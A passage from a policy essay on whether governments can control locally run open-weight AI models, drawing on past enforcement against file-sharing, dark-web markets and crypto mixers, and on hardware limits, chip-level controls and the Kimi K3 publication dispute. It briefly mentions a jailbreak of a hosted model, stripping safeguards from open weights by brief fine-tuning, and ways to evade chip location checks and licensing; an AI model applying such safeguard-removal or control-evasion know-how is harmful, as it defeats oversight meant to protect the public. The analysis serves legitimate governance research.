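Prosecutors hope that imprisoning one developer will discourage others. The best evidence of deterrence comes from the months after the Samourai arrests, when several companies reacted at once. The company behind Wasabi, another Bitcoin wallet with a mixer, shut down its mixing server in June 2024, but the wallet remained available and other people started running servers for it. Anonymous developers copied Samourai's published code, released it under the name Ashigaru and got its mixer working again.

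Enforcement seems to have deterred operators with a registered company strongly and authors only weakly. Research on mixers also continued after the arrests, with the zkMixer proposal appearing in 2025. The growth of Railgun may mean that developers learned from the Tornado Cash cases to build in some screening, roughly as the Dutch court had asked. Users may also simply have preferred a mixer that exchanges were less likely to reject.

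These few cases can't show how many people decided not to write software. Speakers on the DeFi Education Fund panel said that legal uncertainty was driving developers out of the Netherlands and the EU, but they were industry lawyers and advocates with an interest in Pertsev's appeal, and they gave no figures. A proper test would compare how the number of contributors to privacy software changed after the arrests with how it changed for similar software that carries no legal risk. GitHub's public records would make that possible, at least for developers who work under a stable name.

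The threat of prosecution also kept some lawful software from users. The French company ACINQ makes Phoenix, an ordinary Bitcoin payment app with no mixer. In May 2024, days after the Samourai arrests, ACINQ withdrew Phoenix from American app stores because it couldn't tell whether prosecutors would see the company as a money transmitter. It brought the app back eleven months later, in April 2025, when the Justice Department changed its policy.

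Privacy tools also have users who would lose more without them. Bota Jardemalie, a human rights lawyer who received asylum after Kazakhstan pursued her, told the panel that such tools let civil society function as financial rules tighten, and that authoritarian governments use Western financial standards against their opponents. Although her example doesn't show that Pertsev was innocent, it does show that deterring developers can harm civil society as well as deprive criminals of mixers.

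The same objection applies to AI research. Nobel and colleagues note that openness lets outside researchers examine AI systems, and cite a study in which Meta's open model Llama 3.1 matched leading closed models at diagnosing difficult medical cases. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, some proposals in Congress would make it a crime to upload or download certain open models. A hospital or university with a legal department would probably stop using the models as soon as such a law passed. Someone planning to use a saved copy for a more serious crime would have less reason to stop, because they would already be risking a heavier penalty.

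Deterrence should work better on the developers of large models than on mixer developers, because training a large model costs too much to do anonymously. But a state can deter only developers within its legal reach, and Kimi K3 came from a Chinese company. Many of the people who strip the safeguards from published models live in countries that could prosecute them, but the work is cheap enough to do under a false name, as Ashigaru's developers did when they built on Samourai's code.

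## Which chokepoints held, and does a local model have them?

Prosecuting developers seldom took their software away from people who already had it. It made more difference when the companies between the software and its users withdrew, especially when many did so at once. The table gives the results for each of the six places where a state can act.

| Place of control | File-sharing | Tor markets | Mixers |
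|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Some companies closed; installed copies kept working | Police left Tor's developers alone | Courts convicted developers; Tornado Cash kept running |
| Operator | Most users moved to other services | Most trade moved to other markets | Custodial mixers closed; Tornado Cash's core contracts had no operator |
| Hosts and distributors | Blocking many sites worked better than blocking one | Seized servers closed markets and identified users | Websites, relayers and wallets withdrew; use fell sharply |
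| Payment channel | Little leverage over free copies | Payments exposed some sellers; Monero hides many | Exchanges turned users away; Circle froze its stablecoin |
| Hardware | Any home computer would do | Any home computer would do | Any home computer would do |
| User | Lawsuits and warnings worked for about six months | Hundreds of arrests; little risk to ordinary buyers | Ordinary users left more readily than hackers |

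None of these actions ended the activity it targeted. Use of Tornado Cash, the clearest case of suppression, stayed low for more than two years. The larger British blocks also reduced piracy, at least for the three months that researchers observed. Closing a single service, such as kino.to or AlphaBay, mostly moved people elsewhere.

### Why some actions worked

Enforcement has more effect on people who have to keep returning to a source, as drug buyers do. The DVD program DeCSS and the Liberator gun files only had to be downloaded once, and court orders did little to keep people from getting them.

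A local model is like DeCSS in this respect, while a hosted model is more like a market. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that it needed an export license to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). A similar letter to Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, would not affect copies that people had already saved. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of countries that depend on foreign AI, advises them to keep lawfully obtained weights and the means to run them rather than rely on continued access to a download site.

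Drug sellers and buyers also had to trust strangers, and the police could damage that trust. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (2023) followed the trade for longer after Operation Bayonet than the studies of Dream Market and Reddit did. It linked two markets whenever the same seller was active on both. These links almost vanished after the operation and had not returned when the data ended, although the network based on shared buyers was resilient. This is the best evidence that Bayonet had a lasting effect on sellers. But the links would also have vanished if sellers had merely learned to keep their accounts on different markets separate, without selling any less.

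Somebody who runs a model at home has no trading partner who might be a police officer, except when downloading the model. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, across several countries. A person who wants a version without safeguards may have to trust a stranger's upload, which could contain something harmful. Police could exploit that trust, or just let people suspect that they had. If the developer has published a digital fingerprint, users can check an unmodified copy against it, but a modified copy won't match even if it is harmless.

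Mixer users needed exchanges to turn their coins into ordinary money, and drug sellers needed the mail, but someone downloading a free model needs neither. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a critique of American export controls, Stout (2026) points out that open weights cost almost nothing to copy and produce no revenue that a government could embargo. After the download, the user pays only for hardware and electricity.

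States also did better when people relied on a few services and the state could affect most of them at once. It was not enough for one service to be dominant. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) examined Bitcoin payments on 31 markets between 2013 and 2019, of which 24 closed abruptly because of raids or scams. Total trade fell only temporarily after closures, because users quickly moved to other open markets. Tornado Cash users had a harder time because the main websites, the largest relayers and several major wallets all withdrew within a short period.

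Downloads of open-weight models are concentrated too. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. But the use of local models is scattered across private machines. This makes the EU's 2019 copyright directive harder to enforce, according to Techdirt's *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (2026), because the directive assumed that people would share material mainly through a few giants such as Google and Facebook. People who generate pictures on their own computers don't need those platforms. Downloads can also move to other channels. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved applicants, but somebody leaked them a week later and they became available by torrent, according to *Democratising AI* (2023).

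A mixer gets worse as people leave, and Cristodaro and colleagues compare the withdrawals from Tornado Cash to a bank run. A saved copy of a local model gives the same answers whether the model has one user or a million, though the last remaining user would miss out on bug fixes and new fine-tuned versions. A ban could therefore frighten away most users without making the model less useful to the rest.

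The availability of lawful substitutes is the only condition that local models clearly meet. British film pirates could subscribe to Netflix, and people who want help with an essay or a spreadsheet can use a hosted model, which is often better than anything they could run at home. Many of them would lose little if local models became illegal. But a hosted model is no substitute for people whose requests it would refuse, or for a doctor who doesn't want patient records to leave the building.

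### What still ties local users to other people

It is much harder to copy and run a strong open-weight model than to copy and play a song. At 100 megabits a second, downloading Kimi K3 would take about a day and a half. That would discourage a casual user, but BitTorrent was designed to distribute large files.

The cost of a suitable computer is a bigger obstacle. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, expected an earlier Kimi model to need two $10,000 Macs to run at home, and K3 has almost three times as many parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Most people who want K3 will therefore have to use a hosting company. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, such companies in effect become part of an open model's distribution system. They are also operators that a state can order to stop hosting the model.

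In K3's license, Moonshot asks for paid commercial agreements with some of the businesses that offer the model. The newsletter Interconnected argues that such contracts bring Moonshot further within the reach of American law: "With revenue comes regulability." If the US government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American firms could no longer honor the contracts. This gives the government leverage over commercial hosting of K3, but not over someone who runs a saved copy for private use.

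Only a few organizations can train a model as strong as K3. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, argue that this chokepoint is weakening. They cite Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the public internet by participants who didn't have to trust one another. K3 has nearly forty times as many parameters. Size is only a rough guide to a model's ability or training cost, but such groups are apparently still far from replacing a company like Moonshot.

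Without new releases, local users would be left with aging models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open one. It also notes that people with the weights can use a model but can't improve on it the way its developer can. They can still fine-tune it or connect it to better software tools.

How much a model's age matters depends on the task. A hacker with an old model has to attack systems that defenders may have repaired with the help of newer models, so the old model probably becomes less useful for hacking over time. But a model that can produce convincing fake nude pictures today will still be able to do so in ten years.

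Companies have more reasons than individuals to stay connected to a supplier. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, says that firms which host open models may offer support, contractual protections and established security controls. A company that runs the model itself has to arrange these. It also has to install its own fixes, since the developer of an open-weight model can't make users adopt an update, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. A hospital or bank would probably pay for this help and drop a model that its suppliers refused to support, but a criminal with a working copy can do without support.

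### Others who have compared AI with earlier cases

Hu and Rong also use Tornado Cash to argue that governments will struggle to control decentralized AI. They say that in some cases nobody can be held responsible, and in others the responsible person can't change the system. Tornado Cash is their example of the second problem, because its contracts kept running after a Dutch court sent Alexey Pertsev to prison. They conclude that deterrence failed because punishment had no effect on the running code.

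That conclusion is too strong, because the code can keep running while people stop using it. Brownworth and colleagues found that users reacted most strongly to the sanctions, while the firms that process transactions reacted less. Hu and Rong acknowledge that volumes fell because intermediaries complied. A home user of AI doesn't depend on intermediaries in the same way, so the comparison with Tornado Cash supports Hu and Rong's pessimism about local models better than it supports their account of Tornado Cash.

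Hu and Rong list four things a government needs before rules can work: somebody to address, a way to see whether that person complies, authority over them, and a system that the person can change. Local models differ from Tornado Cash on the last point, since anyone who runs a model at home can delete it or turn off the computer. Local police often have authority over that person, but they lack a way to find out who is running which model. Hu and Rong propose building restrictions into the blockchains and other shared systems that AI agents use, but a model that works offline doesn't need those systems.

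They also describe Spore.fun, a project whose AI agents issue their own cryptocurrency, pay for their own computing and start new agents when their tokens reach a certain value. They say even its creators can't shut it down. Yet these agents need someone to supply computers and someone to buy their tokens, and a state could pressure both. An ordinary model on a disconnected laptop has fewer outside dependencies.

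MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, draws the opposite conclusion from earlier enforcement. He wants to ban open models that fail a safety assessment, but not open models in general. He argues that governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people disobey. Outlawing a dangerous model, in his view, would drive it underground, where ordinary people and companies would find it as unattractive as anything else on the dark web. He also points out that a US ban can reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies.

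MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary users, especially of very large models. The British blocks and the Tornado Cash sanctions show that many people give up when a service becomes inconvenient or legally risky. He is less convincing when he says that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on cloud servers. The LLaMA leak shows that weights can spread by torrent, and smaller models can run without cloud servers. MacCarthy doesn't estimate how much a ban would reduce use. He sees companies and customers outside American jurisdiction as the main difficulty, and hopes that China will cooperate against narrowly defined dangers such as biological weapons.

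Stout agrees with MacCarthy that companies offering access to models are the practical place to intervene, but opposes banning the models. He contrasts weights with quantum computers, which need bulky cooling equipment that officials can trace. Khawam is more optimistic than Stout about export controls, but thinks they can work only at the right chokepoints.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* supports its warning about displacement with a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organization had prohibited. The survey shows that some employees break workplace bans, but it can't show how much the bans reduced use, because a leader who suspected one employee would count toward the 69% even if a thousand others obeyed the rule.

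In Washington, a more common comparison is with Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment the US government paid to remove from American telephone networks. An essay in Lawfare reports that seven senators cited that removal program when they asked the Commerce Department to scrutinize Chinese models, and that a defense bill gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. The comparison works well for organizations that the government can inspect or that depend on its money, but not for a model on a private laptop, which the government won't inspect.

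### How far the earlier cases can be trusted

Researchers have mostly studied the months just after an enforcement action, when its effect is likely to be greatest. Even a longer study can mislead. Cristodaro and colleagues had almost three years of data after the Tornado Cash sanctions, but most of the mixer's recovery came later.

Some of the apparent suppression may also be unmeasured displacement. Cristodaro and colleagues counted only the official Tornado Cash contracts, not copies of them. Studies based on Bitcoin payments miss drug sales in Monero, and counts of visits to known piracy sites miss films that people share on disk. These gaps make enforcement look more effective than it was. They would be worse for local models, because using one leaves no public record.

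Growing demand creates the opposite error, as it may have for the early Tor markets. AI use is also growing quickly. If total demand tripled and a ban halved the number of local users there would otherwise have been, use would still rise by half, and researchers might call the ban a failure.

Copyright owners also did much of the enforcement against file-sharing at their own expense, because they believed copying cost them sales. The developer of an open-weight model wants people to copy it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright probably doesn't protect weights in any case, which makes it hard for a developer to sue even those who break the terms of a license. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concedes that these people are also difficult to find. Stout thinks a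 ban on open models would benefit a small group of American AI companies, so some firms may have a commercial reason to support one. But they couldn't sue people for copying somebody else's free model, so the state would have to do most of the enforcement itself.

The earlier cases offer no guidance on hardware as a chokepoint, because the software in all of them could run on an ordinary computer, which is not enough to run Kimi K3.

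## What hardware does a local model need, and can the hardware be controlled?

A computer reads a model's weights for every word it generates, so it needs enough fast memory to hold them. Graphics cards, originally developed for video games, combine fast memory with the kind of arithmetic models need. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Many small models fit on one, but the largest open-weight models would need dozens.

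### How much memory do the weights take?

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them half a byte each, which comes to about 1,400 gigabytes. The files Moonshot published are a little larger, at 1,560 gigabytes, because it stored some of the parameters more precisely. Holding those files in memory takes 49 graphics cards of 32 gigabytes each. The program also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the conversation.

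Developers usually train models with two bytes per weight, which allows 65,536 different values, while half a byte allows only 16. To fit weights into half a byte, engineers divide them into small blocks and give each block its own scale. If a block's scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.0337 is stored as the whole number 3 and read back as 0.03. These rounding errors usually reduce quality slightly at half a byte, and more below that. Users can shrink a two-byte model to about a quarter of its size this way, but they can't shrink K3 much further because Moonshot already compressed most of its weights.

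A patient user could manage with fewer than 49 cards. K3 produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it uses only some of its weights for each token. AMD, which makes chips that can run K3, says each token uses about 103 billion weights, or roughly 52 gigabytes. A program could in principle leave the weights on a disk and read only the ones it needs. With a disk that delivers 10 gigabytes a second, each token would take about five seconds and a 500-word answer about an hour. A person with one important question might wait that long, but the machine would be too slow for work that takes a model thousands of steps.

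Running K3 at a normal speed is expensive. The cheapest RTX 5090 at the online store Newegg cost $6,599 on November 15, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. At that price, 49 cards cost about $323,000, not including the computers to hold them. A business would more likely buy a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 data-center chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each.

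### Running a model on one card

Qwen3.8 27B, a recent Chinese open-weight model, has 27 billion parameters. They take 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is too much for any gaming card, but 13.5 gigabytes at half a byte (four bits) each. CodeSOTA's *Model fit guide / RTX 4090 24GB* estimates that an earlier Qwen model with 35 billion parameters takes 17.5 gigabytes at four bits each. A 32-gigabyte card can hold the same model more precisely, at six bits each, which takes 26.3 gigabytes according to CodeSOTA's *Local AI model fit for RTX 5090 32GB*.

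| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | 32 GB cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, half a byte each | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, six bits each | 35 billion | 26.3 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, two bytes each | 27 billion | 54 GB | 2 |
| Kimi K3, as published | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 49 |

AMD reports that Qwen3.8 27B writes up to 51.8 tokens a second on one of its 32-gigabyte graphics cards and up to 24.5 on a Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a processor for compact PCs and laptops. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so even the slower machine can write several times faster than most people read. These are AMD's own early figures.

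Nvidia's RTX 5090 once sold for less than $2,000. Its price had reached $5,090 by early September 2026 (TechSpot, *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090*, 2026), and it rose by another $1,500 in the next ten weeks. Scarcity has therefore more than tripled the price without any new law. The increase would be a good test of how a very large tax might discourage home use, but nobody seems to have measured whether fewer people now run models at home. Many of them don't need to buy anything, because the RTX 3090, released in 2020, already had 24 gigabytes of memory.

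### How far behind are models that run at home?

In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that anyone with one RTX 5090 could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, for example, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

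Epoch AI has not updated that estimate for consumer hardware in more than a year, and a newer forecast suggests a longer lag. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects one RTX 5090 to match GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from June 2026, in roughly 18 months. Closed models had reached GLM-5.2's level by the winter of 2025–26, so a gaming computer would reach it about two years later, twice the upper end of Epoch AI's range. Osman founded a local AI company and has no obvious reason to be pessimistic about the technology. But "matching" a model can mean many things, and his forecast covers only one case.

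Models that run on the same hardware keep improving. Epoch AI's data include two models that need about the same memory because each has about 8 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 30% on the science test in April 2024, when random guessing among the four possible answers would have scored about 25%. A DeepSeek model of the same size scored 61% thirteen months later. If a government had frozen graphics card sales in between, people who already owned cards could still have run the better model.

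### How far behind are the best open-weight models?

The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the best closed ones, though few people could run them at home. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

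AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Nobody defended the simulated networks, so these results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

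The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's cyber skills. It rated the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the general gap about six months. Epoch AI found an average general gap of four months between January and May 2026. In October, Epoch put the cyber gap at six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened since AISI's study.

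*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models are four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. A model may have seen public questions during training, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

An attacker doesn't always need to wait for open models to catch up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

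Paying a hosting company is also much cheaper than buying the hardware. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs about $46 at the developer's advertised prices. The price of 49 graphics cards would pay for about 7,000 such attacks.

### How many capable machines do people already own?

Nvidia doesn't publish how many of each card it has sold, so outsiders can only estimate the number. Steam, the largest store for computer games, has well over 100 million users a month. If one in fifty of them had a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, more than two million computers could run a model like Qwen3.8 27B at half a byte per parameter. This estimate leaves out Apple's computers, whose processors can use ordinary memory to run models, and machines that people bought for work.

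Very few individuals own hardware that could run K3 at a normal speed, but far more machines can run a smaller model. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 gigabytes of memory at half a byte per parameter, and most gaming computers of the past several years have that much.

Hardware controls would therefore come too late for small models, but they could still affect most of the machines needed to run the largest models, because the people who would need those machines haven't bought them yet.

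### Export controls and location checks

The American restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022, is the most developed of the hardware controls that governments have discussed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 possible controls by how close they are to working, and export controls are among the few already in operation. Ansari cites an assessment that they have mostly kept the best chips from spreading, although some reach China through other countries.

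*The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a smuggling network that used false paperwork to ship at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 a chip, that is more than 5,000 chips. Twenty H100s can just hold K3's weights, so the network moved enough hardware for roughly 250 copies. Although 5,000 chips is a modest number for a country that wants to train leading models, it is plenty for a group that wants to run one.

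Export controls also don't restrict machines in the exporting country. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the United States has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. An American who wants to run a Chinese model at home can buy the same graphics card as before. And export controls didn't prevent Chinese companies from training the models.

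Location checks could make chip smuggling harder. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. Several dozen servers around the world could narrow the location down. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and thinks a software-based version could be built soon.

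A smuggler could evade the location check by keeping a chip offline, so the check needs a penalty for failing to respond, such as disabling a chip when its location can't be verified. Even then, the check shows only where a chip is, so it wouldn't detect someone in Ohio using a legally bought card for fraud.

### Chips that check what they run

A more ambitious control would build rules into the chip. In one design, thousands of small circuits each control an essential part of the chip. Every calculation uses up part of an allowance, and when it runs out, the owner needs a new digitally signed license. Without a license, the circuits stop and the chip produces errors. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100.

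Another design, FlexHEG, puts a second processor next to the AI chip inside a sealed case. The second processor monitors the instructions and data that go in and out of the chip. Without revealing the model or the data, it can report to a regulator that the owner has followed a rule. If someone opens the case, the second processor can erase its secret keys and permanently disable the chip.

Ansari says both designs still need research. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that measure their own use, and another four years to get enough of them into service. The total is five and a half to eight years, and by then people will own many more ordinary cards.

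*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes hardware checks as an alternative to restricting publication. Developers could still release weights, but chips would enforce three rules. Large training runs would have to leave a signed record. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, to prevent unauthorized copying. Every chip would have to check in at regular intervals or lose some of its abilities, though offline machines could instead use a license that the owner renews periodically.

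These rules fit data centers better than homes. The signed record applies only to training above a certain size, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research finding that a few dozen examples and a few minutes of training can remove a model's safeguards. The record would therefore miss the kind of training that is the paper's main concern. The restriction to approved machines is also hard to reconcile with publishing weights, because a file that anyone can download will run on any chip that lacks the check, including every card sold so far. To enforce the rule, a developer would have to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could read them.

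*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares such encryption to the systems meant to stop people from copying films. DeCSS, which defeated the protection on DVDs, is a discouraging precedent. A modern chip can protect a key much better than a DVD player could, but Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly broken into the secure part of Intel's processors. A single leaked copy of the decrypted weights would also work on any older card.

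The same paper describes a more radical approach, in which the company Taalas builds a model's weights permanently into a chip. The chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second, roughly ten times as many as a graphics processor. A state could count and trace such chips like any other product, but a customer who took one home would have a local model that nobody could recall.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts that old chips would stay outside the system for years, and compares this to the international ban on ozone-depleting chemicals, which let countries phase them out gradually. A gradual phase-out makes sense if the danger depends on the total amount of computing, as it may for training the largest models, but less sense if the danger is a single person with a single machine, because that person can keep using an old one.

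A chip that slows down instead of stopping has a similar weakness. One proposal would reduce a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its license expires. A card that now generates 50 tokens a second would still generate one every two seconds, enough for a 500-word answer in about 20 minutes. That would be too slow for long automated attacks but fast enough to answer a few dangerous questions.

### Earlier devices that refuse a task

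Manufacturers have already tried to prevent devices from doing particular jobs. In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards, Nvidia built a limiter into new gaming cards that detected mining and slowed it down. Miners defeated it within about a year.

Nvidia had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It designed both the chips and the software that controls them, and it was looking for one well-known calculation that miners run repeatedly. Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and so does the software that sharpens the picture in many games. Even if a card could detect a language model, it couldn't easily distinguish generating a phishing email from generating a polite reminder to a customer, because the arithmetic is the same.

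On the other hand, Nvidia was only trying to make its cards less attractive to miners, and it didn't seal the chip in a case that destroys itself when opened. A system like FlexHEG should last longer, though it would cost more and would have to survive attacks by foreign governments as well as hobbyists. Even a limit that lasts a year may be useful if defenders need that year to repair their systems.

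Lawmakers in several American states, including New York, California and Washington, have proposed requiring 3D printers to check designs and refuse to print gun parts. These checks can fail because many gun parts resemble ordinary brackets and tubes, and a small change to a design can keep the software from recognizing a part without affecting how the part works. Many hobbyists also know how to replace the printer's software. Checking an AI model looks harder, because a model has no physical shape to examine.

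A graphics card could compare a model's digital fingerprint with those of banned models. But a modified copy wouldn't match, and users often modify models by fine-tuning them or storing them at lower precision. Blocking copies of banknotes is much easier, because central banks print a special pattern on the notes that color copiers can detect. A developer could put a similar mark in a model's weights, but users could try to remove it by editing the weights, and the card would have to check for it in every program its owner runs.

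### Registering large purchases

A state could instead require sellers to record who buys a lot of hardware. One New York bill would have required a background check on anyone buying a 3D printer that can make a gun. Ansari considers a registry of advanced AI chips feasible fairly soon, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. The manufacturer could give each chip a number, and each owner would report any sale.

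This would work best for data-center servers. They are expensive, few companies sell them, and the buyers are mostly businesses that want a warranty and technical support. A criminal group that ordered an eight-chip server to run K3 would at least have to invent a plausible company.

Gaming cards would be harder to track. If shops had to report anyone who bought more than eight at once, a buyer could still collect the 49 cards for K3 by buying seven at each of seven shops, or buy them second-hand from people who don't report sales. Power use might reveal the buyer, since 49 RTX 5090s can draw about 28 kilowatts, as much as 19 space heaters. But Ansari points out that power use alone doesn't distinguish AI from other heavy computing, and no published study shows how often a search based on power use would lead to the wrong building.

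A reporting threshold for large purchases would not catch someone who runs Qwen3.8 27B on one graphics card. To catch that person, the state would have to register individual cards. The resulting list would name millions of people, most of whom bought a card to play games, and it would not show which of them had downloaded a model.

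## Can a state stop weights from being published?

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, a state has to deal with only one company, whereas controlling graphics cards would mean tracking millions of buyers. The company knows where every copy is and can still test the model, delay the release or withhold the files permanently. After publication, anyone who downloads the files can pass them on, and nobody has a complete list of who holds them.

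### Switching off a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it at any time. Anthropic received a US order to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, and both models were off worldwide by the next day. The order barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented.

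The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen it used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and thought other public models could find them too. This is the company's own account, and it had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it.

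The Commerce Department's order stopped the use of two leading models within a day, but the department revoked it within a month. A trade agency of the Shenzhen city government lists the revocation in its bulletin of July 6, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026).

When a hosted model is shut down by mistake, its customers lose access for a few weeks, but a mistaken decision to publish weights is permanent because no order can recall the saved copies. A state that wants to control weights must therefore decide before the release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

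### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released the weights eleven days later, on July 27. The model scored near the top of standard tests and cost far less to use than comparable American models. During those eleven days, the Chinese government could have stopped publication by giving an order to one company. The US government had no such authority over Moonshot and could only threaten penalties for publication.

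Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had used Fable 5 for large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A White House official also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

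Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the allegation technically weak and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 came out too late to have much influence on K3. The June order supports Lambert's doubts, because it shut off Fable 5 for part of the five weeks before K3's launch. But Moonshot could have used other American models, so the timing does not fully clear the company.

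Officials considered declaring a national emergency to restrict transactions involving Chinese models, banning the models from government systems, and having intelligence agencies and financial regulators send warning letters. They also discussed applying export controls to what American companies obtain from abroad, an idea that Just Security calls puzzling. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the administration was also weighing sanctions against Chinese labs accused of distillation.

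Another possibility was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. In June, before K3 came out, the department put off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the list, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center (深圳市商务发展促进中心).

Most of these measures would have deterred American customers or damaged Moonshot's business without preventing publication. An Entity List designation restricts what a company can get from American suppliers, but Moonshot already had everything it needed to post the files. The threat of sanctions could have persuaded a company with large American revenues to keep its weights private, but it did not stop Moonshot.

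### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

On July 24, three days before the weights came out, technology companies published an open letter against restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Just Security, 179 companies signed it, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. The companies argued that open weights let universities and small businesses build on advanced models without paying for the most expensive ones, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They also argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

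The companies conceded that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They replied that closed models have dangers too, because outsiders can't easily detect a closed model's faults and hackers can break into the company that keeps it.

Many of the signatories make money from open models. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to run them, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers to run them, and Hugging Face distributes them. Self-interest is a less obvious reason for Google and OpenAI to have signed, because their best models are closed, although both publish some weights.

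Anthropic did not sign. Critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety as an excuse to protect its business. On July 27, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the people planning them are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

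The Tornado Cash sanctions support Amodei's argument, since hackers were less willing than ordinary users to give up the mixer. But the argument applies only to a ban on use. A rule that kept a dangerous model from ever being available would also prevent criminals from downloading it.

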